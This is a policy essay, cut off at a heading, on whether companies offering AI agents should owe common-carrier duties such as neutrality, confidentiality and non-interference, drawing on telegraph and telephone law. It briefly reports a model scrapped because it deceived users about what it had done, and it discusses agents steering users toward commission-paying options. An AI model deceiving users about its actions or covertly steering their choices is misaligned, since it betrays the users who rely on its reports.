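# Should AI agents that act as intermediaries carry common-carrier duties?

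## AI agents as intermediaries, and what a common carrier is

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a person, such as buying a train ticket, where a chatbot would only answer questions about train times. To do this, it has to act as an intermediary between its user and the people and businesses the user deals with, as a broker or a telephone exchange does. This gives the company that runs the agent some control over what passes between them.

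Older intermediaries of this sort had special legal duties. The best-known example is the common carrier, a business that offers to carry goods, people or messages for the public and must serve everyone on reasonable, equal terms. Railways and bus lines are common carriers, and American lawmakers and courts placed similar duties on telegraph and telephone companies. Whether companies that offer AI agents should owe the public similar duties is an open question.

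These products are new. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, July 2025) announced software that could read a user's calendar, navigate websites and stop to ask the user to log in. That agent waited for a request, but late-2026 agents often start by themselves. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) advertises two examples for its Dots agents: noticing that an internet bill has gone up and looking for a better deal, and noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, then starting a refund request once the user approves.

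### How a request travels

A user who acts through an AI agent usually depends on companies in three roles. The agent provider offers the agent to users. The model provider runs the underlying AI model and often sells access to it. The platform is the service on which the agent acts, such as a shop, a bank, an insurer's website or a social network.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find last year's car insurance policy. The agent provider's software combines the user's words with its own standing instructions, whatever it has stored about the user, and a list of tools the model may call, such as searching the mailbox or opening a web page. It sends all of this to the model provider as text. The model returns text, which may be a request to use a tool, such as a mailbox search for "renewal". The agent provider's software runs that search with the access the user granted earlier and sends the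 results back to the model. The loop repeats, many times on a long task, until the model produces an answer or an action on a platform, such as a completed form.

The contents of the mailbox reach the model provider as well as the agent provider, unless the model runs on the user's own device. The outcome depends on decisions made at several points, including instructions that the agent provider wrote and the user never sees.

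One company often fills two of the roles. OpenAI, for example, builds the models that its own Dots run on. Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that OpenAI now routes different Dots tasks to different models to save computing power. Two errands from the same user on the same day may therefore go through different models.

An agent can use a website as a person would, by clicking and typing, or it can connect through a protocol, a shared technical standard for communication. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) describes two existing protocols. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents from different companies find and communicate with one another. Platforms do not have to cooperate with agents. Retailers differ in how much they let agents do on their sites, and Amazon blocks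 outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

To be useful, a personal agent needs access to the user's mail, calendar and accounts, and a means of payment. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) lists a wallet for Dots that completes purchases with the user's approval, and sign-in to websites through a password manager. OpenAI also plans to give each Dot its own email address, to which users can forward messages. Komaitis and Chowdhury think this kind of delegation raises questions that an ordinary login did not: which agent is acting, for whom, with what permission, and for how long. They worry that in a long chain of agents, platforms and tools, an action may remain technically traceable while nobody is accountable for it.

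### How many people use them

Meta's Muse is the consumer agent with the best public figures. It opened in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people had set one up by October 21. Osmonbekov reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) that a quarter of them used it daily, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200. Not everyone who sets up an agent relies on it, though. According to internal Meta data that The Information described in *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, some weeks after launch a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and over 4 million used it in any way. Muse reached the UK in late November, according to The Week's *Muse* (2026).

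OpenAI launched Dots in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI says ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business accounts (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). The subscriber figure is a rough upper limit on how many people could use a Dot at present, but it doesn't show how many do.

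Surveys suggest that most people do not yet use AI agents. Rijo's *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (2026) covers a survey of 7,675 people in which 8% of American adults were using agents and 18% thought them a good idea. The 40% in the title is the share willing to let an agent act for them. Sataua's *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (2026) cites a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans had no plans to use AI for their holiday shopping. Still, a single launch brought agents to several million people within weeks. Rules written now would apply to a market whose customs are still forming.

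### Renewing the car insurance

An invented example can illustrate most of the arguments about these duties. A user tells an agent, "My car insurance runs out this month. Sort it out." The agent searches the user's old emails for the policy, the renewal notice and anything about past claims. It compares five insurers. The best suitable policy costs $1,150 a year. Another insurer charges $1,210 for the same cover and pays the agent provider a $60 commission on each sale; the other four pay nothing. The agent chooses a policy, writes to the old insurer to cancel, and pays the new one.

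The errand is close to what agents already do. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a test in which the journalist Casey Newton's Dot helped to fill in an insurance broker's document by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget papers. It also drafted an email to a lawyer.

The agent provider holds four distinct powers over the insurance errand.

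The first is the power to read. An agent searching for "accident" finds the insurer's letters, and perhaps a message from the user's sister about who was really driving. The sister is a correspondent, someone whose messages an agent reads because they wrote to its user, and nobody asked her permission. Confidentiality concerns what the provider may keep from her message or use for another purpose, and simple faults can breach it as well as deliberate use. Meta calls Muse "a secure, private personal AI agent" in its announcement *Introducing Muse* (2026). Two months later, some Meta employees were worried that Muse might be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data, according to internal posts described in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026).

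The agent also has the power to favour some options over others. The provider earns $60 if the agent picks the more expensive policy, and the user, who sees a recommendation and a price, loses the same $60 without knowing it. Steering means moving a user's choice towards an option that benefits the provider or a third party. The commission in this example is invented, but Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. The provider's incentive to steer depends on how such a fee works. If every insurer pays the same flat sum, the provider gains nothing by preferring one to another. If the fee is a percentage of the price, the provider earns more from expensive policies, and if only some insurers have signed up, it earns nothing from the rest.

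Sine (2026), in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, expects agents like Muse to compare insurance plans soon and warns that they could favour companies that pay for placement. Sine recommends an open naming system for agents, like the one for web addresses, but is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, and so has an interest in the proposal. The warning is sound regardless of the proposal, because fees for placement create an incentive to favour the companies that pay them.

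The provider can also alter or block what the user sends. If the user wants the cancellation letter to complain about a mishandled claim, the agent might soften the complaint, leave it out, or send the letter a day late, after the old policy has renewed. It is harder to tell which changes are improper than it was for a telegram, because the user often wants the agent to choose the words. But the user has not agreed to changes that serve somebody else or that the agent never mentions. Unmentioned changes are a practical worry. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

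Approval screens help with some of this. Ortiz describes an interface that lets users watch, stop or redirect their Dots. A user who must approve the payment will at least see the $1,210. But an approval screen for the more expensive policy doesn't have to show the cheaper one the agent passed over.

Last, the provider can refuse service. It may close the user's account, decline to handle insurance at all, or stop halfway because something in the emails looks like fraud. For a user who has entrusted one agent with mail, passwords and payments, refusal is more disruptive than losing access to a shopping site. The insurer's website can also turn the agent away, but a duty on the agent provider would not prevent that.

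### Carriers, utilities and fiduciaries

American judges have long defined the common carrier in much the same words. In *Phillips v. Public Service Commission*, a Pennsylvania court in 1937 quoted an early definition, "any man undertaking to carry the goods of all persons indifferently", and thought that nobody had improved on it. "Indifferently" here means without choosing among customers.

A private carrier, by contrast, carries only for those it has agreed to serve and may refuse anyone else. In *Jones v. Ferguson*, the only question was whether Jones was a common or a private carrier. The Arkansas Supreme Court held that a common carrier must carry for everyone who offers the kind of goods it usually takes and tenders reasonable payment. A furniture haulier therefore need not take cattle. The Illinois judge Heard added two limits for passenger carriers, which must take all who apply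 so long as they have room and no legal excuse for refusing. According to EBSCO's *Common carriers*, the US Supreme Court accepted in an 1872 case about the express company Wells Fargo that dangerous cargo could be such an excuse.

On this account, whether a business is a common carrier depends on how it presents itself. A company that advertises an agent to anyone willing to pay $20 a month looks like one in that respect. A firm that builds an agent for one bank under a negotiated contract looks more like a private carrier.

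A public utility is a business that supplies something people cannot easily do without, such as water or electricity, under a regulator that oversees its prices and service. Some businesses, such as railways, can be both public utilities and common carriers. EBSCO traces the constitutional distinction between ordinary businesses and those with a special obligation to serve the public to *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a Supreme Court case about grain elevators and railroads. The case for treating a business as a utility usually rests on how much people need it and how few alternatives they have, but a bus company with several rivals on the same route can still be a common carrier.

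A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests before their own in matters that person has entrusted to them. Trustees and lawyers are fiduciaries. Their central obligation is the duty of loyalty, and some scholars want agent providers to owe it to their users. Komaitis and Chowdhury compare AI agents with insurance agents and brokers, who act for other people on incomplete information and may depart from their wishes. A human agent in the legal sense normally owes loyalty to the person they act for, but calling software an agent does not by itself place that duty on the company that provides it.

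The main difference is that a carrier is impartial among its customers, while a fiduciary is partial to one. If the $60 commission decides the choice of insurer, the agent violates both standards. Under a rule of neutrality it wrongs the four insurers that did not pay, and under a duty of loyalty it wrongs the user. The standards require different conduct when partiality would help the user. A loyal agent would play the insurers off against each other and not reveal the most its user is willing to pay. A neutral go-between would owe the insurers the same treatment it owed the user, if they counted as its customers at all.

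A telegraph company delivered a message to a recipient the sender had named. Carrier duties therefore apply fairly naturally to the cancellation letter, which also has a known sender and destination, but much less naturally to the choice among five insurers, where the user named a result and left the agent to find the recipient.

### Four questions in one

"Should AI agents be common carriers?" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

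1. Which duty? Carriers owed a bundle: to serve everyone, to treat like customers alike, to keep messages secret, and to deliver them unaltered (non-interference). The bundle comes apart. A legislature could require confidentiality of agent providers and leave them free to choose their customers, or impose loyalty instead of neutrality.
2. Who owes it? The agent provider is the obvious candidate, but the preference for one insurer might come from the model provider's training, and the refusal from the insurer's website. A duty on one company in the chain may miss the conduct of another.
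3. To whom? The user is one possibility. The five insurers have an interest in fair comparison, the old insurer in receiving a genuine cancellation, and the sister in what becomes of her email. What the user wants from the agent may be just what one of the others objects to.
4. How would anyone check? The user sees one recommendation, and each insurer sees only whether it made the sale. To learn whether the $60 tipped the choice, somebody would have to know what the agent would have picked had the commission not existed.

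## What the law required of telegraph and telephone companies

The duties of American telegraph companies came from state statutes, federal acts and the common law, the rules that judges build up from decided cases. Judges who agreed on a duty often gave different reasons for it. The industry was competitive at first. According to *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*, the census of 1851 counted 75 companies with 21,147 miles of wire. Western Union later dominated the industry and was a party to most of the leading cases.

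### Serving everyone, in turn

Indiana's statute, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Pendleton* (1887), was typical. Any company telegraphing for the public had to accept messages from individuals and other telegraph lines that paid the usual charge. It had to send them "with impartiality and good faith" and in the order it received them. A customer whose message the company neglected or postponed could collect $100. Messages to and from officers of justice went first, and a company could arrange with newspapers to send news of general interest out of turn.

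The rule about the order in which telegrams were sent mattered because a wire had limited capacity and many telegrams were about prices. A clerk who moved one merchant's cotton order ahead of another's could decide which of them got the better deal. In *The Law of Telegraphs and Telegrams* (1865), Dwight found similar clauses in so many states that he thought they had a common origin.

Penalties were harder to collect than a reader of the statutes would expect. Dwight describes a California case about a law with a $500 penalty. A customer gave a message to a company whose line went only part of the way, and a second company refused to carry it further. The customer sued the second company and lost, because the court thought the "sender" was the first company, not the customer. A user whose instruction passes from an agent provider to a model provider and then to a platform could have the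 same problem if the law gives rights only to each company's immediate customer.

A customer's rights also depended on where along the route the failure happened. In April 1883 William Pendleton sent a telegram from Shelbyville, Indiana, to Ottumwa, Iowa. It reached the Ottumwa office that evening, but the address was outside the company's delivery district, so the office mailed a copy, which arrived the next morning. Indiana law required delivery by messenger anywhere in the town, and the state's courts awarded Pendleton $100. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award because Indiana had no power to regulate deliveries in Iowa. Nine years after that ruling, in *Western Union Telegraph Company v. James*, the Court upheld Georgia's $100 penalty for messages sent from other states to addresses inside Georgia. The Court's *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Boegli* (1920) explains that Congress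 replaced these state rules with a single national one in 1910, when it put telegraph companies under the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator.

Earlier, in the 1860 *Act to facilitate Communication between the Atlantic and Pacific States*, the U.S. Congress had offered up to $40,000 a year for ten years, and the use of public land, to whoever would build a telegraph line from Missouri to San Francisco. In return, the builder had to open the line to all citizens, charge no more than three dollars for ten words, and send messages "impartially" in the order they were received, except that government messages had priority.

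An 1866 act, which the U.S. Congress codified under the title *Telegraphs*, let any telegraph company build across public land and along post roads, and take timber and stone for the purpose. A company that wanted these rights had to accept the act's conditions in writing. Government telegrams then had priority, at rates the Postmaster General set, and the United States could buy the whole network at an appraised price. A company that refused to transmit the communications the act provided for, chiefly the government's own, faced a penalty of $100 to $1,000. Private customers still relied mostly on state law and the common law for equal treatment.

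### Equal prices

*Western Union Telegraph Company v. Call Publishing Company*, a 1901 U.S. Supreme Court case, involved two daily newspapers in Lincoln, Nebraska, that received Associated Press reports over Western Union's wires. The *Call* paid $75 a month for up to 1,500 words a day, or $5 a month for each 100 words of daily service. The *Nebraska State Journal* paid $1.50 for the same amount of service, a rate that would have cut the *Call*'s monthly bill to $22.50.

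The *Call* won at trial but lost on appeal. The Nebraska Supreme Court had no doubt that the company owed duties like a carrier's, and its 1895 opinion in *W. Union Tel. Co. v. Call Pub. Co* described a telegraph company as "a public carrier of intelligence". But the two papers received service under different conditions, which could justify some difference in price. Nobody had offered evidence of how much, and the court refused to let a jury guess. The *Call* won again at a second trial, where the jury received stricter instructions, and that verdict stood.

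Western Union's main argument before the U.S. Supreme Court was that no law governed interstate telegraph prices, because Congress had passed no rule on them and the states could not make one. The Court found this "startling". It held that the common law applied until Congress changed it, and that the common law forbade any difference in charge "not based upon difference in service". Where the service did differ, the difference in price had to bear some reasonable relation to the difference in service.

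This is a workable definition of neutrality, but it puts a heavy burden of proof on the customer. The *Call* knew both prices and still needed two trials, because Western Union held the facts about costs. An insurer that an agent passed over would start with less information, since it would not know what the agent provider received from the insurer's rivals.

The rule also allowed much favouritism. The Associated Press was a cooperative whose member newspapers shared reports. Western Union carried those reports on favourable terms, and the association gave Western Union its business and discouraged members from supporting rival lines. A newspaper outside the association could insist on the ordinary telegram rate, but it had no right to the association's news and could not easily match the association's costs.

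Dwight describes an 1856 English decision that shows how a company could defend such an arrangement. Reuter, who collected news for sale, promised to send it only over one company's line in return for a rebate of half the price. The statute required service "without favor or preference", but the court allowed the rebate as payment for collecting news and bringing in business. An agent provider could similarly describe the $60 commission in the insurance example as payment for bringing in a customer or for the technical work of connecting to an insurer's website.

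### Dealing with rivals

Telegraph companies also had to carry messages for their competitors, and tried to avoid it. The Atlantic and Pacific Telegraph Company carried messages from Nevada and Cleveland to New York, but needed Western Union's lines to reach the cables to Europe. Western Union refused to take a message unless its rival produced a signed authorisation (a power of attorney) from the original sender.

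The New York Court of Common Pleas rejected that condition in 1873. Every telegram to Europe would have had to wait in New York for the document to arrive by post, and the rival would have had to give up the business. New York's statute excused a company from carrying messages for a competitor with a parallel line, and Western Union pointed out that the two companies competed between Nevada and New York. The judge replied that only the rest of the message's route mattered, and the rival had no line beyond New York.

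Western Union said it was worried about fraud, and it had some reason to be, since it had recently had to pay heavy damages after a swindler used forged telegrams to get $10,000. But the judge found that the company's own operators in that case had known the message was not from the bank it named, so the case did not justify demanding written authority for every message. Western Union could, however, require a rival's messages to show when they reached New York and which company had brought them.

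The distinction would be useful for AI agents. If a bank asks which agent is calling and on whose behalf, it is asking for something like the label the judge allowed. But if it demands a new paper authorisation for each transaction, it has in effect refused the agent, even if it cites security as the reason.

Telephone companies soon faced similar claims. One was *State v. Delaware & A. Telegraph & Telephone Co* (1891), in the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Delaware. The company ran the only telephone exchange in Wilmington. It had connected Western Union's telegraph office, but would give the rival Postal Telegraph Cable Company a telephone only if Postal promised not to use it for telegraph business. The restriction came from an 1879 settlement of a patent dispute, in which Western Union gave up its telephone patents and received, among other things, a 17-year exclusive licence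 to use telephones in telegraphy.

The telephone company argued that it was only a licensee and had to obey the patent owner. The judge held the exclusive licence void. A patent owner could keep an invention for private use, but once it had opened the invention to the public through a common carrier, everyone in the same class could use it on the same terms. The opinion relied on how essential the telephone had become to business, and followed *Munn v. Illinois*, the grain-elevator case. The ruling is a precedent for requiring equal access from a company that controls a patented technology and has no local competitor, but it is a weaker precedent for a market where customers can choose among several providers.

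### Keeping messages secret

A telegraph operator had to read a message to send it, so secrecy was a more pressing problem than with sealed letters. Many operators thought professional honour was enough to protect secrecy. Technology's Stories (2014) reports that early telegraphers tended to resist legal remedies for eavesdropping. It cites the engineer George Prescott, who wrote about secrecy in 1860 as a matter of ethics.

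Iowa's legislature made it a crime for an operator to reveal a message to anyone but the addressee or the addressee's agent or attorney. Pennsylvania prohibited anyone working on a telegraph line from using or disclosing a message's contents without the consent of the sender or the recipient. An operator who read a merchant's order and bought the goods first would have broken the Pennsylvania law even if he told nobody about the order. The ban on use would also have covered an agent provider that mined the sister's email for its own purposes. Dwight thought, however, that the remedy for a wilful breach was against the employee and not the company, which would have left the company with little to lose.

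These statutes didn't settle whether a court could demand telegrams. Companies kept the originals of messages to defend themselves against claims of error or forgery, and some laws required them to do so. One rule that Technology's Stories describes made companies keep copies for three years and produce them under a proper subpoena, a court order to hand over evidence. In 1879 a grand jury in St. Louis demanded the messages among a list of named men, according to the Missouri Supreme Court's *Ex parte Brown*. In *United States v. Hunter* (1882), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, the demand covered every telegram that one office had sent or received over two weeks.

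Thomas Cooley, a justice of the Michigan Supreme Court and one of the country's best-known writers on constitutional law, made the fullest argument against such demands in *Inviolability of Telegraphic Correspondence* (1879). He noted that the law already protected sealed letters, even a criminal's, because nobody could find the guilty ones without opening the innocent ones. He argued that telegrams deserved the same protection because businesses and families could no longer manage without them. If a statute promised secrecy while courts ordered disclosure, he wrote, the law's promise was "a deception".

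Cooley also thought telegrams were unusually poor evidence. Senders paid by the word, so they left out whatever the recipient already knew, and many wrote in code. A stranger could easily misread such messages. And a legislative committee or a business rival could get hold of them just by starting a proceeding.

The opposing argument was that absolute secrecy would give murderers and swindlers a safe way to plan, and Cooley admitted that it sometimes would. He also accepted that the sender, the recipient and the company could use a telegram in a dispute among themselves, but he objected to demands by outsiders. Courts took him seriously, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was still discussing his article in 1894, in *In re Storror*. But his rule did not prevail, and judges came to treat telegrams as evidence they could order a company to produce, provided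 that the demand identified the messages sought.

During the disputed presidential election of 1876, both parties sent instructions by telegraph to the states where the count was in doubt. William Orton, Western Union's president, resisted demands from Congress for the messages. The House Judiciary Committee answered that Congress had unlimited power to compel a telegraph company to produce them, according to *The Legal Status of Telegrams*, a newspaper article of the period. Copies later leaked to the press from Western Union's files showed that Democrats had tried to bribe the state boards that certified the vote, as American Heritage recounts.

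An older and more serious allegation is that Western Union secretly let supporters of the Republican candidate, Rutherford Hayes, see Democratic telegrams during the dispute. The telegrams supposedly reached them through William Henry Smith, a senior figure at the Associated Press and a close friend of Hayes. The friendship and the company's Republican ties suggest a motive, but they don't prove that Western Union passed on the messages. The later leak is much better established, and was possible because the company had kept copies of the telegrams.

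### A message worth $20,000

The duty to deliver messages unaltered was weaker than it sounds. On June 16, 1887, Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, sent a coded telegram telling his buyer in Kansas, William Toland, that he had already bought 500,000 pounds of wool. Their code word for "I have bought" was "bay", but Toland received "buy" and read the message as an order. He bought about 300,000 pounds, and Primrose lost more than $20,000 settling with the sellers.

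The telegram had cost $1.15. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1894), that was all he could have recovered.

The evidence narrowed the mistake to the wire between a relay station in Brookville, Kansas, and the next station, Ellis. The Brookville operator had the correct words on paper and sent them on, but the Ellis operator wrote "buy" instead of "bay". In Morse code, "a" is a dot and a dash and "u" is two dots and a dash, so one extra dot could turn "a" into "u". The weather at Ellis had been fine. Western Union's own agent in Philadelphia testified that a careful operator could not easily confuse the two letters, though an interruption on the wire might add a dot.

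Western Union relied on the terms printed on the back of its form, which Primrose said he had never read. A customer could pay 50% extra to have a message "repeated", meaning telegraphed back to the first office for comparison. The company limited its liability for any mistake, even a negligent one, to the price of the telegram if the message was not repeated and fifty times the price if it was. A customer who wanted full cover had to buy insurance, which cost 2% of the insured amount for distances over 1,000 miles, or $400 for a loss of $20,000. The company also disclaimed all liability for errors in coded messages.

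The justices upheld the repetition rule. They reasoned that Western Union still offered to take responsibility for an extra charge, and that the sender knew best whether a message was worth it. They added that the company could not have guessed what was at stake because the message was in code. Contract law generally limits damages to losses both sides could have foreseen, so Primrose would have had trouble recovering his losses even without the printed terms.

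His lawyers replied that a customer can prove that a telegram arrived wrong, but only the company knows how it happened. They also quoted Maine's highest court, which had asked why a company should charge extra to guard against its own negligence. Several state courts agreed with Maine, and two justices dissented in *Primrose*. Even courts that accepted such terms often said that the terms would not excuse fraud, wilful wrongdoing or gross negligence.

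Recipients sometimes did better than senders because they had never agreed to the form. Dwight describes a New Yorker who ordered two hand bouquets from a Philadelphia florist. An operator misread "hand" as "hund" and changed it to "hundred", so the florist prepared two hundred bouquets. The florist recovered the loss from the company. Many courts also made an exception for grief. According to Atkinson's *What the Telegraph Can Teach Us About the Moral Economy*, nearly half of the state courts that heard claims over undelivered telegrams about a relative's illness or death allowed damages for emotional distress. Her article *Telegraph Torts* describes these courts as a significant minority, mostly in rural states, and traces their rulings to the idea that a company serving the public had duties to families as well as to commerce.

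### Why only some carrier duties applied

A railway that lost a parcel was usually liable even if it had not been careless. In *Primrose*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply that rule to telegrams. Telegraph companies had to "serve all customers alike", the Court wrote, "but they are not common carriers". Other courts, including one in Delaware, called telegraph or telephone companies common carriers.

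In *Off the Rails* (2024), Ray tries to explain the contradiction. He argues that American law used one name for two kinds of business, which he calls tracks, and that judges confused both with a third group, public accommodations.

| Kind of business | What puts a company in it | Must serve all alike? | Liable for loss without fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track one: traditional carriers | Offers to carry people or goods for the public, and takes custody of them | Yes | Yes |
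| Track two: franchise holders | Uses a power or privilege granted by government | Yes | No |
| Public accommodations | Offers its services to the public generally | Yes | No |

The law held traditional carriers strictly liable because of the risk of theft. A wagon driver alone with a customer's goods could sell them and report a robbery, and the customer could never prove otherwise. Making the driver pay for nearly any loss removed the temptation. A telegraph company received words and sent signals, so it had no goods to steal, and *Primrose* observed that a message cannot be embezzled.

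The duty to serve everyone had a different basis. Telegraph companies strung wires over land they did not own, often using eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use. According to Ray, a company that accepted such help took on a duty to the whole public in exchange. The opinion in *Call* also bases equal rights to service on the sovereign powers that the state had lent the company.

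Ray's account explains the telegraph cases well, but it is partly an argument about what judges should have said. Many judges relied on *Munn*, under which a business could acquire public duties just by becoming important to the community. Ray considers *Munn* a mistake that distorted everything after it. Dwight, writing before *Munn*, called the point about custody "rather ingenious than solid". He thought the main reason for a carrier's strict liability was the public nature of its work, which applied to telegraphs as much as to wagons.

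Companies that offer AI agents don't fit neatly into this scheme. They do not need eminent domain to sell a subscription, so they would not ordinarily be franchise holders. They look like public accommodations because they offer their agents to anyone who pays, and according to Ray, that status alone carries a duty to serve all alike. The concern about theft, an old reason for strict liability, may suit some agents better than it suited the telegraph. An agent with a wallet and passwords holds things that somebody could misuse, and a user who loses $60 to an undisclosed commission would find the loss about as hard to prove as the wagon driver's customer did.

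The telegraph companies' duties and their limited liability also supported each other. A company that had to accept every customer's message at a modest price could not investigate each one or insure it for whatever it might be worth. Courts gave telegraph companies some protection from libel suits for similar reasons. Ray stresses that the companies got this protection because they already had to serve everyone, and that giving a business the same immunity doesn't turn it into a carrier. Granting protection in exchange for these duties was easiest to defend when the customer had chosen the words. If an agent drafts the cancellation letter itself, its provider has a weaker claim to be excused for what the letter contains.

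### The telephone and the computer

The Communications Act of 1934 put telegraph and telephone companies under a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and gathered most of their older duties into one statute. Section 201 requires a carrier to provide service on reasonable request and to keep its charges and practices "just and reasonable". Section 202 forbids unjust or unreasonable discrimination among customers for like service, which is close to the rule in *Call*. A carrier may still charge different prices for different services.

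Two other sections deal with confidentiality. Section 705, which was section 605 in the original act, forbids people who handle a communication from revealing its contents or existence, apart from listed exceptions. One exception is a subpoena from a court, so Congress sided against Cooley. Section 222, which Congress added in 1996, covers what a carrier learns from running the service, such as whom a customer calls, when and for how long. A carrier generally needs the customer's approval to use those records for anything beyond the service that produced them, and it must certify each year that it follows the FCC's rules on them. Both sections rest on the assumption that the company doesn't need to understand the conversation, whereas an agent asked to find an insurance policy in a mailbox has to read the mail.

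For decades the Bell telephone companies also controlled what customers could attach to their telephones through tariffs, the price lists and conditions that carriers filed with the regulator. Bell's tariff prohibited the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear. The FCC took Bell's side, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 1956. The court held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

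The *Carterfone* decision of 1968 applied this principle to an electronic device. The Carterfone was a cradle that held a telephone handset and passed the sound to and from a two-way radio, so someone in the field could talk to someone on the telephone network. Bell argued that it needed control of all equipment to protect the network. The FCC found no evidence that the Carterfone did any harm and struck down the tariff, while allowing telephone companies to set reasonable technical standards. Customers could later attach answering machines, fax machines and modems made by other companies. The decision is an attractive precedent for letting users bring their own agents to a platform, but agents could do more kinds of harm. The Carterfone only passed sound through the network, while an agent may log in to accounts, move money and read other people's posts.

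By the 1960s customers were using telephone lines to reach distant computers, and the FCC had to decide whether companies that processed data should have the same duties as companies that transmitted it. It considered the question for two decades in the Computer Inquiries. In the first, which ended in 1971, the FCC distinguished communications from data processing, but many services combined the two and had to be classified case by case.

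The second inquiry drew a clearer line in 1980, applying carrier duties only to "basic" services. These moved the customer's information from one place to another without changing its content. "Enhanced" services, such as voicemail and searchable databases, used computers to act on the content or form of the information, to give the customer different or additional information, or to let the customer work with stored information.

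The FCC required carriers that owned the lines to sell plain transmission to competing computer companies on the same terms that they gave their own enhanced services. It also required AT&T, the largest carrier, to run its enhanced business through a separate subsidiary. In its third inquiry, in 1986, the FCC relied less on separate subsidiaries and more on rules for equal connection to the network. Congress wrote a similar distinction between transmission and enhanced services into its 1996 definition of telecommunications, which later helped defeat the FCC's net neutrality rules in court.

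Almost everything an agent does counts as enhanced service. In the insurance errand, the broadband company transmits the cancellation letter, while the agent searches stored mail, compares policies and composes text, all of which is processing. Extending the telephone companies' duties to agents would therefore mean applying them to services that the FCC deliberately left out. It left them out partly because many companies could compete to process data as long as the few that owned the lines had to treat them equally. If a handful of agent providers came to control access to customers as telephone companies once controlled the lines, that reason for leaving processing alone would be much weaker.

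## The case for neutrality rules on AI providers

The FCC chose not to regulate data processing because the market was competitive. Supporters of neutrality rules think AI lacks that competition. A few companies now supply most of the leading models and often compete with their own customers.

Some proposals would regulate how a model provider treats the businesses that build on its model, including independent agent providers. Others would regulate assistants, the consumer products that answer questions and increasingly act as agents. The second group concerns which assistant a user ends up with and which sellers and sources it shows them.

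### Suppliers that compete with their customers

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a rule at the model layer. Its argument starts from a conflict of interest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send requests to the model. They also sell their own applications, so a start-up with a coding or shopping agent may be buying its most important input from a direct competitor. That competitor could cut off the start-up's access or, less visibly, answer its requests more slowly.

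Investments create a similar conflict. OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models among others, so OpenAI has a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that no law would stop it from doing so, though they offer no evidence that it has.

For market shares, they rely on estimates from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. It estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a combined 88%. But OpenAI alone had half the market at the end of 2023 and lost its lead within two years, so the market leader doesn't appear to have a secure monopoly.

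Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market may produce a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its customers during the months it is ahead. This is a real danger for a start-up, which can fail in a few months. But a temporary lead is a weaker argument for permanent regulation than the position of Wilmington's telephone company, which had the only exchange in the city.

### The Windsurf case

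The best-known example of a model provider cutting off a customer involves Windsurf, which makes a coding agent. By April 2025 Windsurf had annualized revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. The press reported a deal in early May. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose direct access to Claude 3 Sonnet models within five days. Some frustrated users switched to competing products.

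Anthropic gave two reasons. A spokesperson said it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic also had its own coding agent, Claude Code, and so stood to gain from a weaker Windsurf.

OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. By November 2025, Windsurf offered more than 20 models from several companies, including Anthropic.

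The case shows how quickly a model provider can harm a business that depends on it. The motive is less clear, because Anthropic may really have been short of capacity. The case also suggests that an agent provider can partly protect itself by offering several models, though Windsurf still lost users when it lost one supplier.

A later dispute involved a customer of Anthropic's customer. According to press reports that Ramzanali and Rajan cite, in January 2026 Anthropic restricted the use of Claude by xAI, a competing model provider, through the coding agent Cursor. In May, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) wrote in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, would probably buy Cursor too. Cursor and xAI would then have a reason to favour each other. Ramzanali and Wheeler object to a provider using its control of the model to hold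 back the applications of others, but not to providers building or buying applications.

Telegraph cases support the argument that neutrality rules should require AI providers to serve their rivals. In 1873, Western Union had to carry a competitor's messages to the Atlantic cables, and it could not have refused on the grounds that serving a rival would be odd.

### A draft law for model providers

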